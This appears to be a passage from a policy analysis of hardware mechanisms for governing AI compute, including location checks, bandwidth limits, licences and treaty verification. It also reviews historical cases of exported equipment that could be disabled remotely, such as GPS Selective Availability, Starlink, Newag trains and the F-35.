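### The case for a mechanism with one job

A purpose-bound mechanism could be as simple as a location-only responder, a small circuit with its own secret key that could only sign and return a landmark's challenges. It would have no connection to the chip's memory, so it could not report what the chip was computing, and no connection to the chip's power or clock, so it could not stop the chip.

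A single-purpose circuit is easier to audit than a programmable processor because it never changes. Reviewers could examine the design once, then take apart a few sample chips to check that the factory had followed it. Auditing a programmable processor would show them which rules it was running and who could change them, but not what the rules would be next year.

The circuit also makes promises easier to believe. A seller could promise a buyer in Jakarta that no future American government could use the responder to switch off the chip, and the buyer could believe this without trusting that government's intentions. Rival governments might accept the responder more readily for the same reason, though they would still have to trust whoever ran the landmarks.

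A fixed limit on chip-to-chip bandwidth makes it hard to combine many groups of chips into one large training cluster. The manufacturer sells chips in groups that connect internally at full speed, but the hardware limits how fast they can exchange data with chips outside the group. Large training runs need constant communication between chips, so the limit hinders them while still letting owners run models or train small ones. It works without a licence and reveals nothing about the owner. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* suggests both fixed groups and bandwidth limits as ways to prevent unauthorised training.

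However, a fixed circuit does not restrict how people use its results. A landmark's operator could add a country to the forbidden list, and a vendor could stop supporting any chip that missed a check. By contrast, nobody can remove the bandwidth limit from an honest buyer's chips, even if Washington drops the restriction.

Changes in AI could also make a fixed limit less effective. Some models, known as mixtures of experts, consist of several neural networks that need little communication with each other, so a developer could train them on separate clusters. Splitting up training this way would also help developers get around a programmable limit, but the signers could respond with a new rule.

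### Speed, security and the power to do harm

| | Programmable platform | Location-only responder | Fixed bandwidth limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to deploy | 2 to 4 years if it fits existing servers; about 4 to 8 if chips need a new design | Months in firmware; years as a fixed circuit | Perhaps a year in firmware; several years in fixed hardware |
| Hardware change | A second processor, an interlock and an enclosure | A small circuit with its own key | A limit built into the chip's connections |
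| Attack surface | The processor, its software, the update keys and the enclosure | The circuit and its key | The connections, which an owner might rewire |
| Auditability | Reviewers check the hardware and every update | Reviewers check each design once | Reviewers check each design once |
| Response to a new rule | A signed update | Only a new list of permitted places | New chips |
| Harm if the rule-maker turns hostile | It could stop chips or demand reports from them | It could learn roughly where chips are | It could do nothing to chips already sold |

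A simple mechanism can take longer to deploy than a programmable one. Even a tiny circuit can't be widely used until new chips are designed and owners replace their old ones. Petrie and Aarne estimate this would take about four to eight years for a guarantee processor built into the chip. They think an outside team with $10 million to $100 million could have a programmable system ready in two to four years, if the system were easy to fit to existing servers.

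*Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* includes a draft rule that would recognise location checks 60 days after publication and performance limits after ten months. Mechanisms ready that soon would have to rely mostly on functions already in the chips and on firmware, which the vendor can change, so they would not be purpose-bound. Purpose-bound mechanisms would take longer.

The platform's complexity is a more serious weakness because a single software flaw could free every chip from the rules at once. In their report on treaties, Aarne and Petrie worry that a government might find such a flaw, free its own chips, and then refuse to sign the fix or any other change, which would leave its rivals' chips bound by the old rules.

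They use a simple model of two rival powers to show why this matters. Each power values keeping the agreement at 1, winning an AI race at W, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe at 0. If p is the probability that the race ends in catastrophe, and q is the probability that the first to cheat wins if it does not, then cheating does not pay as long as

W × (1 − p) × q < 1

With illustrative values of 1.5 for W and 0.1 for p, the agreement is stable as long as q is below about 0.74. But a flaw that freed one side's chips from the limits could raise q considerably. If the chips only reported violations, the other side could abandon the limits as soon as it detected cheating. Aarne and Petrie therefore think an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable than one that the chips enforce.

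A programmable platform could also cause harm without a hostile rule-maker. If the signers could not agree on an update before the current rules expired, every chip might stop. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a smaller number of signers extend the existing rules.

### Lowering the limit from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵

As training methods improve, later models could gain the same abilities from less computation. Governments might therefore want to lower a limit on training computation, for example from 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁵.

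On the programmable platform, this looks like changing one number. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a change within a preset range might need fewer signatures than new software. The signers then issue licences that require the new version, and chips still running the old one stop when their current licences expire.

Those licences might last three months, which is long enough for a developer to rush through a large run. Take 20,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and have just renewed their licences. Together they would reach the new limit in about two weeks, and in 90 days they could do

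20,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations

This is six times the new limit. The signers could prevent it by issuing only short licences during negotiations, but a licence server failure would then stop more chips.

The lower limit would also affect models trained before the change. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations was legal at the time, but its log already exceeds the new limit. If the interlocks applied the limit to every computation, the developer could no longer run the model for customers. The update would have to exempt older models or distinguish running a model from training it. If the original software could do neither, the signers would have to approve new software as well as a new limit.

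The purpose-bound mechanisms cannot adapt to the new limit. Inspectors could still use the location-only responder to help confirm which data centre held the chips, but they would need another way to measure training runs, as they did under the old limit.

The fixed bandwidth limit would become much less useful. Suppose its designers had chosen groups of 1,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. A group would need almost eight years to reach 10²⁶ operations, which is too slow to be worthwhile, but it would reach 10²⁵ in about nine and a half months. To restore the eight-year wait, manufacturers would have to sell new chips in groups of 100, and the old groups would remain in use for years. Governments could compensate with inspections, or they could set a very strict limit at the start and accept the burden on legitimate users.

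### Fixing the permitted rules at manufacture

A compromise would be a platform that accepts only rules from a set the manufacturer has permanently fixed. For example, a chip might accept any training limit between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations but no other kind of rule. Governments could lower the limit to 10²⁵, but a hostile rule-maker could not set it to zero or make the chip report on its owner.

The designers of flexible guarantees wanted permanent restrictions like this from the start, but they now think early versions probably cannot have them. Engineers would need a precise language for describing rules, with exact definitions of terms such as "backdoor" and "kill switch", and an unchangeable layer of firmware.

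A numerical range would be much easier to enforce than a general ban on backdoors. But fixing the range would not be enough if an update could change how the chip counts. A hostile rule-maker could make the chip count every operation a thousand times, so that a limit of 10²⁴ stopped a run after 10²¹ real operations. A group of 1,000 chips would perform that many in about 42 minutes. The counting software and any test that distinguished training from running a model would therefore have to be permanent too. Any security flaw in them would also be permanent.

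The lowest permitted limit would determine how much harm a rule-maker could do. With a true limit of 10²⁴, the same 1,000 chips could train for about a month, enough for many universities and smaller companies, but a leading AI developer would still lose most of its ability to train new models. Petrie and colleagues proposed a similar protection in 2024, in which an owner could always return to a permanent set of basic rules, such as a maximum cluster size.

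Aarne and Petrie also consider a "ratchet", under which rules could only become more permissive. It would be easy to build, because owners could decline any update that restricted them further. But it would rule out the change from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵, so it would suit only a treaty that started with strict limits and relaxed them as governments learned more.

For early versions, the designers lean towards a platform that provides evidence but cannot force owners to install updates. After the limit fell to 10²⁵, each chip could prove which version of the rules it was running, so governments could see who had not updated. Governments would need another way to penalise those who refused. A government might also falsely claim to have lost some of its chips.

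The platform could also let owners restrict their own chips. An owner could lock its chips to the 10²⁵ limit for a year, prove this to others, and be unable to remove the lock early. The United States and China could each do this if the other did the same, without either gaining power over the other's chips.

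## How much of an export-control system would serve licensing or a treaty

Export control is bringing into use signed chip identities, timed location checks and monitoring software, and a record of exported chips is planned. Together these are much simpler than either a programmable platform or a sealed single-purpose circuit. Supporters of the staged approach expect them to carry over to licensing and treaties, and some of them would. But a regulator or treaty body also has to establish how much computation someone has done, which isn't necessary for catching smugglers.

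### What each objective has to establish

| | Export control | Domestic licensing | Treaty verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact to prove | A sold chip has not gone to a forbidden country or buyer | A training run stayed below the threshold or had permission | No party exceeded the limit, on declared chips or secret ones |
| Who has reason to cheat | Buyers, resellers and sometimes a seller's own staff | Developers, and perhaps the cloud companies that host them | Governments, including the one whose companies design the chips |
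| Coverage needed | Exported chips of the controlled types | Large clusters in the country | Nearly all AI chips, old and new |
| Tolerable error | Some smuggling, if the checks make it costlier | Rough figures, with audits for cases near the threshold | Less unexplained computation than one forbidden run would need |
| Who must trust the result | The exporting state | The regulator and the courts | Every party, including rivals |

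Export control can be useful despite gaps. Avellar and Grunewald argue that a check that makes smuggling more expensive is worth having, even if some smugglers can get round it.

A domestic regulator can also accept rough figures, since it can turn to inspectors and courts. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Samar Ansari of the University of Chester points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the Act relies on developers' own figures, as Executive Order 14110 did, and that neither created an independent technical check.

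A treaty has to withstand governments that could spend billions of dollars on breaking it in secret. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), therefore sets a much higher standard, under which verification should make a violation many times harder, for example by making a forbidden training run take over 100 times as long.

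### The same location, with or without a forbidden run

An export agency starts with a list of chips that a company has sold and checks whether any have left the permitted region. Treaty inspectors also have to find out whether anyone has chips that are not on the list and what the listed chips have computed, and they have to do this for American developers as well as foreign ones.

With a list of chips, inspectors can check a random sample instead of every chip, though this won't reveal chips that were never listed. If 1% of the listed chips are missing, a random sample of 300 will include at least one of them about 95% of the time, since 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes this kind of sampling for treaties, with inspectors following randomly chosen chips from manufacture to destruction.

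Even for listed chips, knowing the location is not enough. Suppose a company declares a data centre with 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and runs them at 40% of their peak. Each day they perform

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10²³ operations

A single training run using all of this would pass the EU's threshold in 29 days and reach 10²⁶ operations in about 289 days. The company could instead spend those 289 days answering customers' questions with an existing model. The location data would be identical in both cases, because the chips would stay in the same building and reply to the landmark server just as quickly.

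How soon such a data centre could break a treaty depends on the treaty's limit on training. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared proposals for international agreements and found training limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The 10,000 chips would reach the lowest limit in about three days and the highest in almost eight years.

### Chips that nobody has declared

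Koopmanschap and Barten divide treaty enforcement into three tasks: controlling what monitored chips do, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as limits get stricter.

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites and other methods can find most sites with about 10,000 H100s, which draw roughly 10 megawatts, unless the owner deliberately hides them. Smaller sites look much more like ordinary commercial buildings. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, also suggests that intelligence services could probably locate sites down to around 10,000 H100s. The evidence is thin, though, since Koopmanschap and Barten based their figure on a single open research project. They acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to do better, and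 that nobody could fully rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

The data centre in the example is about the smallest that inspectors could expect to find. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so if the site were secret, inspectors would have 289 days to find it before it reached the limit of 10²⁶ operations. If governments lowered the limit to 10²⁵, a site with 1,000 chips could reach it in the same 289 days, and inspectors would be much less likely to notice it.

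Export records could help with this search. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would leave about a million unaccounted for. Accounting for 95% of all chips would be a very good result for an export agency, but the remaining million would be alarming for a treaty because together they could perform 10²⁶ operations in about three days. Hiding that many chips in one place would be very difficult, however.

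A better record of exports would reduce that number and help inspectors estimate how many smuggled chips to look for. It would not help them find secret American data centres whose chips never left the country, or chips made in China.

### Which components carry over

| Component | Export control | Domestic licensing | Treaty verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Already available | Reusable | Reusable after change: rivals must trust the root key |
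| Registry | Planned for exported chips | Reusable after change: add chips at home | Reusable after change: add every party's chips |
| Location check | In development | Almost useless | Reusable after change for declared chips; useless for hidden ones |
| Metering | Usage figures that an owner could falsify | Reusable after change: chips must sign the figures | Useless in its present form |
| Operating licence | Proposed but not required | Reusable after change: tie renewal to permission to train | Reusable after change: the parties must share control |

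Chip identification carries over most easily, because any inspector needs to know which chip is which. Serial-number stickers may be forged, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest using them for a first check and then requesting a signed reply from the chip. An American regulator could use Nvidia's attestation as it is, but a rival government would first want the root key held by someone it trusted. Chips from other makers, such as Huawei, would need their own identities.

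The registry would have to expand, because Commerce's export records show how many chips a customer has received over time but not how many are at a site now, according to Avellar and Grunewald. Approved foreign data centres already keep inventory logs and report twice a year, and a regulator could ask the same of American ones. The regulator would have to set a minimum cluster size. Executive Order 14110 required reports on clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second. The data centre in the example has a tenth of that capacity, so it would have been too small to report as a cluster, even though it could reach the order's separate threshold for training runs.

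For a treaty, the registry would have to start at the factory. Scher and Thiergart think this is feasible for new chips because fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones. Registering the millions of chips already in use would be much harder.

Location checks are of little use to a domestic regulator, which can look up a data centre's address and visit it. They could be useful under a treaty because they reveal only a chip's rough location and may let a government keep foreign inspectors out of a sensitive building. But a check accurate to 50 miles cannot show whether chips have moved from a declared data centre to a secret one in the next town. The chip's secret key would also have to be safe from extraction by a government that has the chip in its own laboratory. Scher and Thiergart estimated that if this required new chips, developing them would take at least two years.

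Licensing and treaties need metering more than any other feature, but export control has produced little of it. The cheapest approach would be to adapt the performance counters that chips already have. Ansari thinks this could work for domestic rules if cloud companies cooperate, but considers it the weakest option against a determined opponent, because the counters were designed for debugging and firmware can access them. For treaties, Ansari favours the sealed enclosure with a second processor.

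Even accurate metering can leave a developer's declaration in dispute. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a developer that declares a run of 10²⁵ operations when its 10,000 chips have performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. The difference may be innocent, because developers often repeat calculations during training to save memory. But it equals about two weeks of work for those chips, so an inspector would have to rule out a second, undeclared run.

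Operating licences are the only one of the five components that could control chips nobody has found, because a hidden chip's licence would still expire. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* mentions using licences in this way, and Scher and Thiergart suggest that chips that are secure enough might not need location checks. However, licences work only on chips built to require them, so a government could still use older chips or make its own without the requirement. Ansari expects many chip-importing countries to reject licences that a single state controls.

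### How ready the mechanisms are

Ansari reviewed 20 mechanisms in April 2026 and rated each on a four-point scale, from deployable now to speculative. Eight are deployable in at least one form. Four are for monitoring: cloud companies' billing records, software that recognises AI training, measurements of power use, and analysis of trade data. One is physical inspection, and the other three are administrative: cloud companies refusing customers, export controls, and rules that require developers to report large runs.

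Timed location checks come next, as something engineers could build without fundamental research. Versions that could resist serious tampering still need research and development.

A treaty would rely on a different group of mechanisms. Ansari puts six at its core:

- meters in the chips;
- records that prove how a developer trained a model;
- the checks a flexible-guarantee processor could make;
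- off-switches in the hardware;
- physical inspections;
- controls on the supply chain for chipmaking.

The first four still need research and development. Inspections are ready now, but they require inspectors and access to buildings rather than chip features.

Ansari estimates that the least mature treaty mechanisms will take six to eight years or more to develop and deploy. Governments can require such mechanisms only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, and Ansari expects that advantage to weaken by about 2032 in a pessimistic case or 2036 in an optimistic one. If work began in early 2027, the mechanisms would be ready between 2033 and 2035 or later, too late in the pessimistic case. The ratings and dates are one researcher's reading of published work, and companies or intelligence agencies may have made more progress in private.

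Ansari would build the system in stages, as would those who want to start with export control, but would begin with domestic regulation. Cloud companies already know how many chips each customer rents and for how long, which is enough to estimate roughly how much computing power a training run uses. Software can also distinguish AI training from other work with 95% accuracy in tests where nobody tries to disguise it. A licensing regime could therefore begin without any of the features being funded for export control, though companies that own their chips would leave no billing records.

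### What a treaty needs besides chip features

Scher and Thiergart stress that inspectors with enough access can often make up for missing technology. In their low-tech plan, each government declares its data centres and counts the AI chips in them. Inspectors check a random sample, point cameras at the chips and watch the exits so that nobody can remove chips unnoticed. They also visit chip factories, while intelligence agencies and whistleblowers help uncover anything a government hasn't declared. Scher and Thiergart think the registry and the chip counts could start within a year if governments were willing.

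To find out what the chips did, they propose "compute accounting". The data centre's operator records every job, and inspectors confirm enough of the records to show that the remaining chip time is too short for a forbidden run. They could do this in several ways:

- They could repeat small parts of a declared training run in a data centre that both sides trust, and compare the results.
- They could limit the bandwidth between groups of, say, 128 chips, using only modified network equipment, cameras and inspections.
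- They could read the code for a permitted job once, record the pattern of its power use, and later check only that the pattern has not changed.

How much inspectors would have to check depends heavily on the limit. In a year, the 10,000 chips in the example could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations. To rule out a run of 10²⁶ operations, inspectors would have to confirm what the chips did for about a fifth of the year, rising to about 92% for a run of 10²⁵. If several data centres could train a model together, inspectors would have to add up the unexplained time at all of them.

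*Verification for International AI Governance*, a study led by researchers at Oxford University, focuses on checking a job without revealing the developer's secrets. While the chips run the job, the system produces cryptographic commitments, short strings that can later be used to check that the data hasn't been changed, without revealing it. The developer later sends the encrypted data to a neutral data centre that the governments built and secured together. Computers there confirm that the data matches the commitments, test whether the job followed the rules, and release only the result.

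Existing chips with confidential computing could produce these commitments, so a treaty might be able to reuse that feature soon, though the feature did not come from export control.

The alternative is to put new verification devices in the network equipment. The Oxford study finds these more promising than new mechanisms on AI chips, because nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Rival governments could make simpler network devices together in older factories, perhaps within months, but the cost and difficulty of large-scale use are still unknown, according to the study.

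If the network devices work, export enforcement will be useful to a treaty mainly for its records and inspection experience. If they don't, governments will need chips that can prove what they have computed, and better location checks will do little to help develop such chips.

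## What happened with other exported equipment that could be disabled remotely

Vipra and other critics predict that a power to monitor or disable AI chips would spread to uses nobody approved. Nobody can yet test this prediction on AI chips, because none needs an operating licence to run. But suppliers of tractors, trains, solar inverters and satellite services have had similar powers for years. Eight well-known cases fall roughly into four types: use as intended, use for a state's new purpose, use for commercial advantage, and suspicion alone.

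| Case | Ordinary purpose of the power | Reported use | Type | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John Deere machines, 2022 | Tracking and locking machines | Locking stolen machines | As intended | One businessman's account |
| GPS Selective Availability, until 2000 | Keeping the best accuracy for the US military | Degrading the civilian signal | As intended | US government documents |
| Microsoft and Nayara, 2025 | Suspending a customer's account | Complying with EU sanctions | A state's new purpose | Both companies confirm the outcome |
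| Starlink in Ukraine, 2022 | Managing where the service works | Cutting coverage during an offensive | A new purpose, but the owner's own | Unnamed sources |
| Newag trains, 2022 | Controlling and diagnosing trains | Stopping trains at rival workshops | Commercial advantage | Hackers' findings, which Newag disputes |
| Deye inverters, 2024 | Monitoring and updating inverters | Stopping units sold outside their territory | Commercial advantage | Owners' reports, which Deye partly disputes |
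| ASML machines in Taiwan | Probably maintenance | None so far | Held in reserve for a state's purpose | Unnamed sources |
| F-35 fighter | Updates and support | None | Suspicion | The Pentagon denies there is a switch |

### Stolen tractors and a plan for Taiwan

In spring 2022 Russian troops emptied a John Deere dealership in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. They shipped some of the farm machines more than 700 miles to Chechnya, then found that someone had locked them remotely. This account comes from a CNN report, republished by CTV News, that relied on one Ukrainian businessman. According to the trade magazine Farm Equipment, the troops took 27 machines worth almost $5 million, and the dealer, Agrotek, locked them. GPS units in the machines showed their route as far as the village of Zakhan Yurt.

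If the businessman was right, the dealer used the lock the way an owner would want. No customer lost anything, so buyers had little reason to object. Bill Foster's plan for smuggled chips similarly combines tracking and locking. But whoever ends up with a smuggled chip has usually paid for it, and may be a company that didn't know where it came from.

The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC is one of its main customers. In May 2024 Bloomberg, citing unnamed people, reported that both companies could disable these machines remotely if China invaded Taiwan (South China Morning Post's *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment*). The Bangkok Post's version adds that ASML had reassured Dutch officials about its ability to do this when they asked, and that the Netherlands had run simulations of a possible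 invasion.

Nobody has shut the machines off remotely, but governments had apparently begun to count on the ability to do so for their own security, which is an early step towards using it for a new purpose. TSMC has kept buying the machines, but this is weak evidence that customers accept remote shut-off, because the shut-off would be aimed at an occupier rather than TSMC, and no other company sells equivalent machines.

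### A sanctions listing and a satellite blackout

The closest real parallel to a sanctions listing that stops chips after their sale is Microsoft's suspension of services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner backed by the Russian company Rosneft. The EU sanctioned Nayara on 18 July 2025, and Microsoft cut off its services within days (Hydrocarbon Processing, *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy*, 2025). EU sanctions were thus enough to interrupt business between an American company and an Indian one.

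Nayara complained that Microsoft had acted "solely" on its "unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions. Nayara moved to the Indian provider Rediff and sued in the Delhi High Court, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*. Microsoft restored all services, including email, just before the hearing, as both companies confirmed to Rediff's news site (*Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara*, 2025).

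Microsoft had already backed down, so the court had little left to decide. *Indian court rules for sanctioned refiner in Microsoft services dispute* (2025), a headline in the trade-control journal WorldECR, nevertheless makes the outcome look like a legal victory, and Nayara thanked the court for its "prompt intervention". The lawsuit probably helped Nayara, but it didn't settle whether a vendor may cut off another customer in the same way.

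The suspension lasted about a week and disabled no machinery. Nayara cut output at its refinery, but Hydrocarbon Processing attributed this to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners wanting to end their contracts. Operating licences would have made the same dispute more damaging. If a vendor stopped renewing 30-day licences for a week, nearly a quarter of the customer's chips would stop working before a court heard the case.

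SpaceX, which runs the Starlink satellite internet service, can choose where its terminals work. In July 2025 Reuters reported that Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, had ordered an engineer to cut coverage in areas including Kherson in 2022, while Ukraine was retaking territory there. Reuters cited three people familiar with the order (Deccan Herald, *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service as Ukraine retook territory*, 2025). The affected area was reportedly near Beryslav, where Ukrainian forces were trying to encircle Russian troops (Kyiv Independent, *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports*). SpaceX called the Reuters report inaccurate.

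People often confuse this episode with another from the same month. Walter Isaacson wrote in his 2023 biography of Musk that Musk had ordered Starlink to disable coverage in Crimea, according to a Reuters report carried by the Daily Asian Age (2025). Isaacson later corrected this, saying that coverage there was already off and Musk had refused to turn it on. That refusal is like declining to sell more chips, whereas cutting off Kherson would be like disabling chips that a customer was already using.

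The Kherson report does not fit neatly into any of the four types. It contains no evidence that Washington asked for the shutdown, and SpaceX had no obvious commercial reason for it. If the sources were right, one man used the power to cut service for a new purpose on his own authority. Ukrainian officials made panicked calls to the Pentagon during the outage and got few explanations. Ukraine kept using Starlink because nothing else could replace it on the same scale.

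### Trains that stopped and inverters that showed a message

In 2022, four Impuls trains belonging to Lower Silesian Railways, a Polish operator, would not start. Newag had built the trains, but the operator had hired an independent workshop, SPS, to maintain them. Dragon Sector, a group of ethical hackers, then examined the trains' software. According to Techdirt's *Train Maker Sues Hackers For Exposing Dodgy Efforts*, they reported code that stopped a train if its GPS showed it had spent time at an independent workshop, or if someone had fitted certain parts without an approved serial number. The dispute now covers 11 trains, according to Railway Technology.

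Newag denies that it blocked the trains on purpose and calls the accusation defamatory (Railway Supply's *Hacker scandal involving Newag trains*). In 2024 it sued SPS and Dragon Sector in Warsaw for defamation and copyright infringement (Krechetov and Savenkova, 2024, *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins*). Techdirt reports that Newag is seeking about $1.7 million in one court and about $1.36 million in another.

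The hackers' evidence is fairly strong because they examined the software itself, though they were helping SPS, a workshop that competes with Newag. Newag's technicians also unlocked some trains, and the company would not say how. Railway Technology reported that the trains failed before they went to SPS, while Railway Supply reported that they failed after SPS had serviced them. Only the second order fits a lock that a rival's workshop would trigger.

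If the hackers are right, Newag made a GPS reading a condition for running the train, much as a chip vendor could make an operating licence depend on a location check. Newag wouldn't have had to send a command because the rule was already in the train, so an auditor who watched only a vendor's servers would miss this kind of lock. The buyer's side needed skilled hackers to remove the lock without Newag's help.

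In November 2024, some American owners of solar inverters made by the Chinese company Deye reported that the devices had stopped working and displayed a message. Inverters convert the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current used in homes. BornCity's *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan* dates the shutdown to 15 November. The American company Sol-Ark sells its own models with Deye hardware inside, and BornCity added a correction saying the shutdown had not affected them.

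Deye told heise online (*Photovoltaics*) that only a few inverters, all in the United States, had shown a pop-up message, and that it had not controlled them remotely. It also said that its contracts ban distributors from selling models that lack certification under UL, the American safety standard, in the United States. EG4 Electronics (2024) said that the messages had mentioned exclusivity agreements, which would suggest that Deye was protecting a distributor's territory. EG4 competes with Deye, so it had a reason to publicise that explanation.

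Both safety and commercial motives could have been behind the lock, since it would keep out uncertified inverters and protect an exclusive distributor. Deye's denial of remote control could be accurate if a check already in the inverters triggered the message. Either way, the homeowners had bought working equipment and were not parties to the distributor's contract.

EG4 and its partner Luxpowertek used the affair to reassure their own customers. The Federal Communications Commission, the US communications regulator, has since added foreign-produced inverters to its list of equipment it considers a security risk. SunSpec's *How SunSpec Certifications Can Support FCC Compliance* explains that an inverter counts as foreign-produced unless its maker builds it in the United States and meets a threshold for domestic components, now 65% by cost and rising to 75% in 2029. Because the definition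 depends on an inverter's origin rather than on whether its maker can switch it off, it also covers inverters from companies that have never disabled anything. Industrial policy may explain the rule as well as security fears do.

### The F-35 "kill switch"

Suspicion alone started a dispute over the F-35, the American fighter jet that many allies fly. After Washington abruptly cut off military aid and intelligence to Ukraine in March 2025, newspapers across Europe asked whether it could also remotely disable its allies' jets. The Pentagon office that runs the programme answered, "There is no kill switch" (Fortune, March 2025). General Frederik Vansina, Belgium's chief of defence, said he had no indication that a remote shutdown was possible, according to The War Zone's *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s*. Officials from several other countries said they controlled their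 own fleets (Defence Industry Europe's *International operators reaffirm sovereign control and operational independence of F-35 fleet*).

The denial is probably true, but foreign buyers still depend on the United States because it controls the regular updates the jets need. Fortune quoted a warning that delays to these updates could leave a whole fleet unable to operate. A chip that relies on its vendor for firmware updates creates a milder version of the same problem, since it can keep running without them.

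What buyers did next is harder to interpret:

- **Canada and Portugal** said they were reassessing their options, according to the military news site SOFX. Canada had already signed a contract for 88 aircraft.
- **Germany** had no plans to cancel its order for 35, although a labour representative at Airbus's defence division wanted it to (Lockheed Martin's *There Is No Kill Switch*). Airbus helps to build the rival Eurofighter.
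- **Spain** ruled out the F-35 in August 2025 and chose European aircraft instead, as Fortune reported. It was also in a dispute with President Trump over military spending.
- **Switzerland** heard calls to cancel its order for 36, mainly in response to American tariffs.
- **Belgium** received its first home-based F-35 in October 2025. Vansina welcomed it as part of a "wall" of more than 700 aircraft protecting Europe (Lockheed Martin, 2025).

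The suspicion made some governments reconsider, but none of these examples shows that a buyer left because of it. Poor relations with Washington explain the Spanish and Swiss reactions at least as well as the suspicion does. Governments that already had the jets, or contracts for them, had few quick alternatives.

### Selective Availability and the systems that rivals built anyway

GPS is the best test of whether giving up a power restores trust. The American military built the system and deliberately made its public signal less accurate, which kept the full benefit for American forces. This practice was called Selective Availability. On 1 May 2000, President Clinton announced that it would end at midnight, making civilian receivers up to ten times more accurate (*Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, 2000).

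Washington had promised in 1996 to stop degrading the GPS signal by 2006, but it stopped in 2000. Lewis (2004), in *Galileo and GPS*, attributes the early end partly to commercial users and partly to Galileo, Europe's planned satellite navigation system. American officials feared that a degraded signal would encourage other countries to build their own systems. The satellites could still degrade the signal after 2000, so users had to rely on a promise that the feature would stay off. In its *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2007), the White House announced that the United States would buy its next generation of satellites without the feature. This would make the decision of 2000 permanent, according to the official GPS website's page on *Selective Availability*.

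European governments still approved Galileo's launch in April 2001, almost a year after Selective Availability had ended (European Commission's *Galileo at a Cross-Road*, 2007). The European Commission's *Galileo* (1999) had proposed the system a year before Clinton's announcement, warning of "serious problems of both sovereignty and security" if Europe did not control the navigation systems it relied on for safety. The Commission had first explored a joint system with the United States, and wanted firm guarantees against disruption and a full role in control. The United States would not share control of GPS, mainly for military reasons.

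The concession did not satisfy Europe, partly because the United States still operated GPS. Galileo's supporters said that a foreign military could still shut it off, though Lewis thought there was no chance of this happening to Europe. Clinton's statement also said that the United States could now deny GPS signals in a particular region. Selective Availability had worked only worldwide, so using it also hurt American civilians. Regional denial would spare them, which arguably made it easier to use than the power Washington gave up.

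Europe had commercial motives for building Galileo as well as distrust. The Commission expected the market for satellite navigation to reach €40 billion by 2005 and wanted European companies to have a share. It also predicted that building Galileo would create 20,000 jobs, according to EUR-Lex's *Satellite navigation*. In March 2002 it was still urging governments not to stay dependent on the American "monopoly", and it called GPS less advanced and less reliable than Galileo (Times Higher Education's *Commission warning 'rings alarm bell' for consequences of Galileo failure*, 2002). Lewis doubted that even a shared role in running GPS would have overcome Europe's wish for independence. As with the ITAR-free satellites, the commercial motives make it hard to tell how much distrust mattered.

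China's reasons were more military and rest on allegations. In 1993 the Chinese ship Yinhe was stranded in the Indian Ocean for 24 days during a stand-off with the United States, which China accused of jamming the ship's GPS. China started work on its own system, BeiDou, the next year, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *BeiDou And Strategic Advancements in PRC Space Navigation*. A retired Chinese officer later said that the army had fired three missiles near Taiwan in 1996 and lost track of the second and third. He blamed GPS and called the loss an "unforgettable humiliation" (Chan, in *'Unforgettable humiliation' led to development of GPS equivalent*).

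Selective Availability probably doesn't explain the lost missiles, because it affected the whole world and the first missile hit its target. The United States might have interfered in some other way, or the missiles might simply have failed. China kept building BeiDou without public proof of the cause and completed the global system in 2020. Countries that adopt it may only replace dependence on the United States with dependence on China, since Beijing could threaten to cut off their access, as the Taipei Times' *China celebrates completion of rival satellite system* (2020) points out.

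The concession may still have done some good. By 2003 the United States had accepted that it could not stop Galileo, and it agreed with the European Union to make the two systems compatible and use a common civilian signal. For AI chips, the timing suggests that a vendor or government should give up an unwanted power before rivals commit to a replacement. It would also have to give up any other power that could achieve the same result.

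### How far the cases apply to AI chips

The power to disable equipment remotely is sometimes used for new purposes. Microsoft's suspension of services to Nayara is well documented, and the evidence against Newag is strong, though the company disputes it. Suspicion that equipment could be disabled remotely can also lead governments to build alternatives, though it is rarely enough by itself.

These cases cannot show how often powers to disable equipment remotely spread to new uses, because they became news only after somebody used such a power or accused someone of having it. A manufacturer that has never used its remote lock leaves nothing to report. Five cases of misuse would be 10% of 50 products with such a power but only 0.1% of 5,000, and nobody has counted the products. Some misuse also goes unnoticed, because a train stopped by hidden code looks like one that has broken down.

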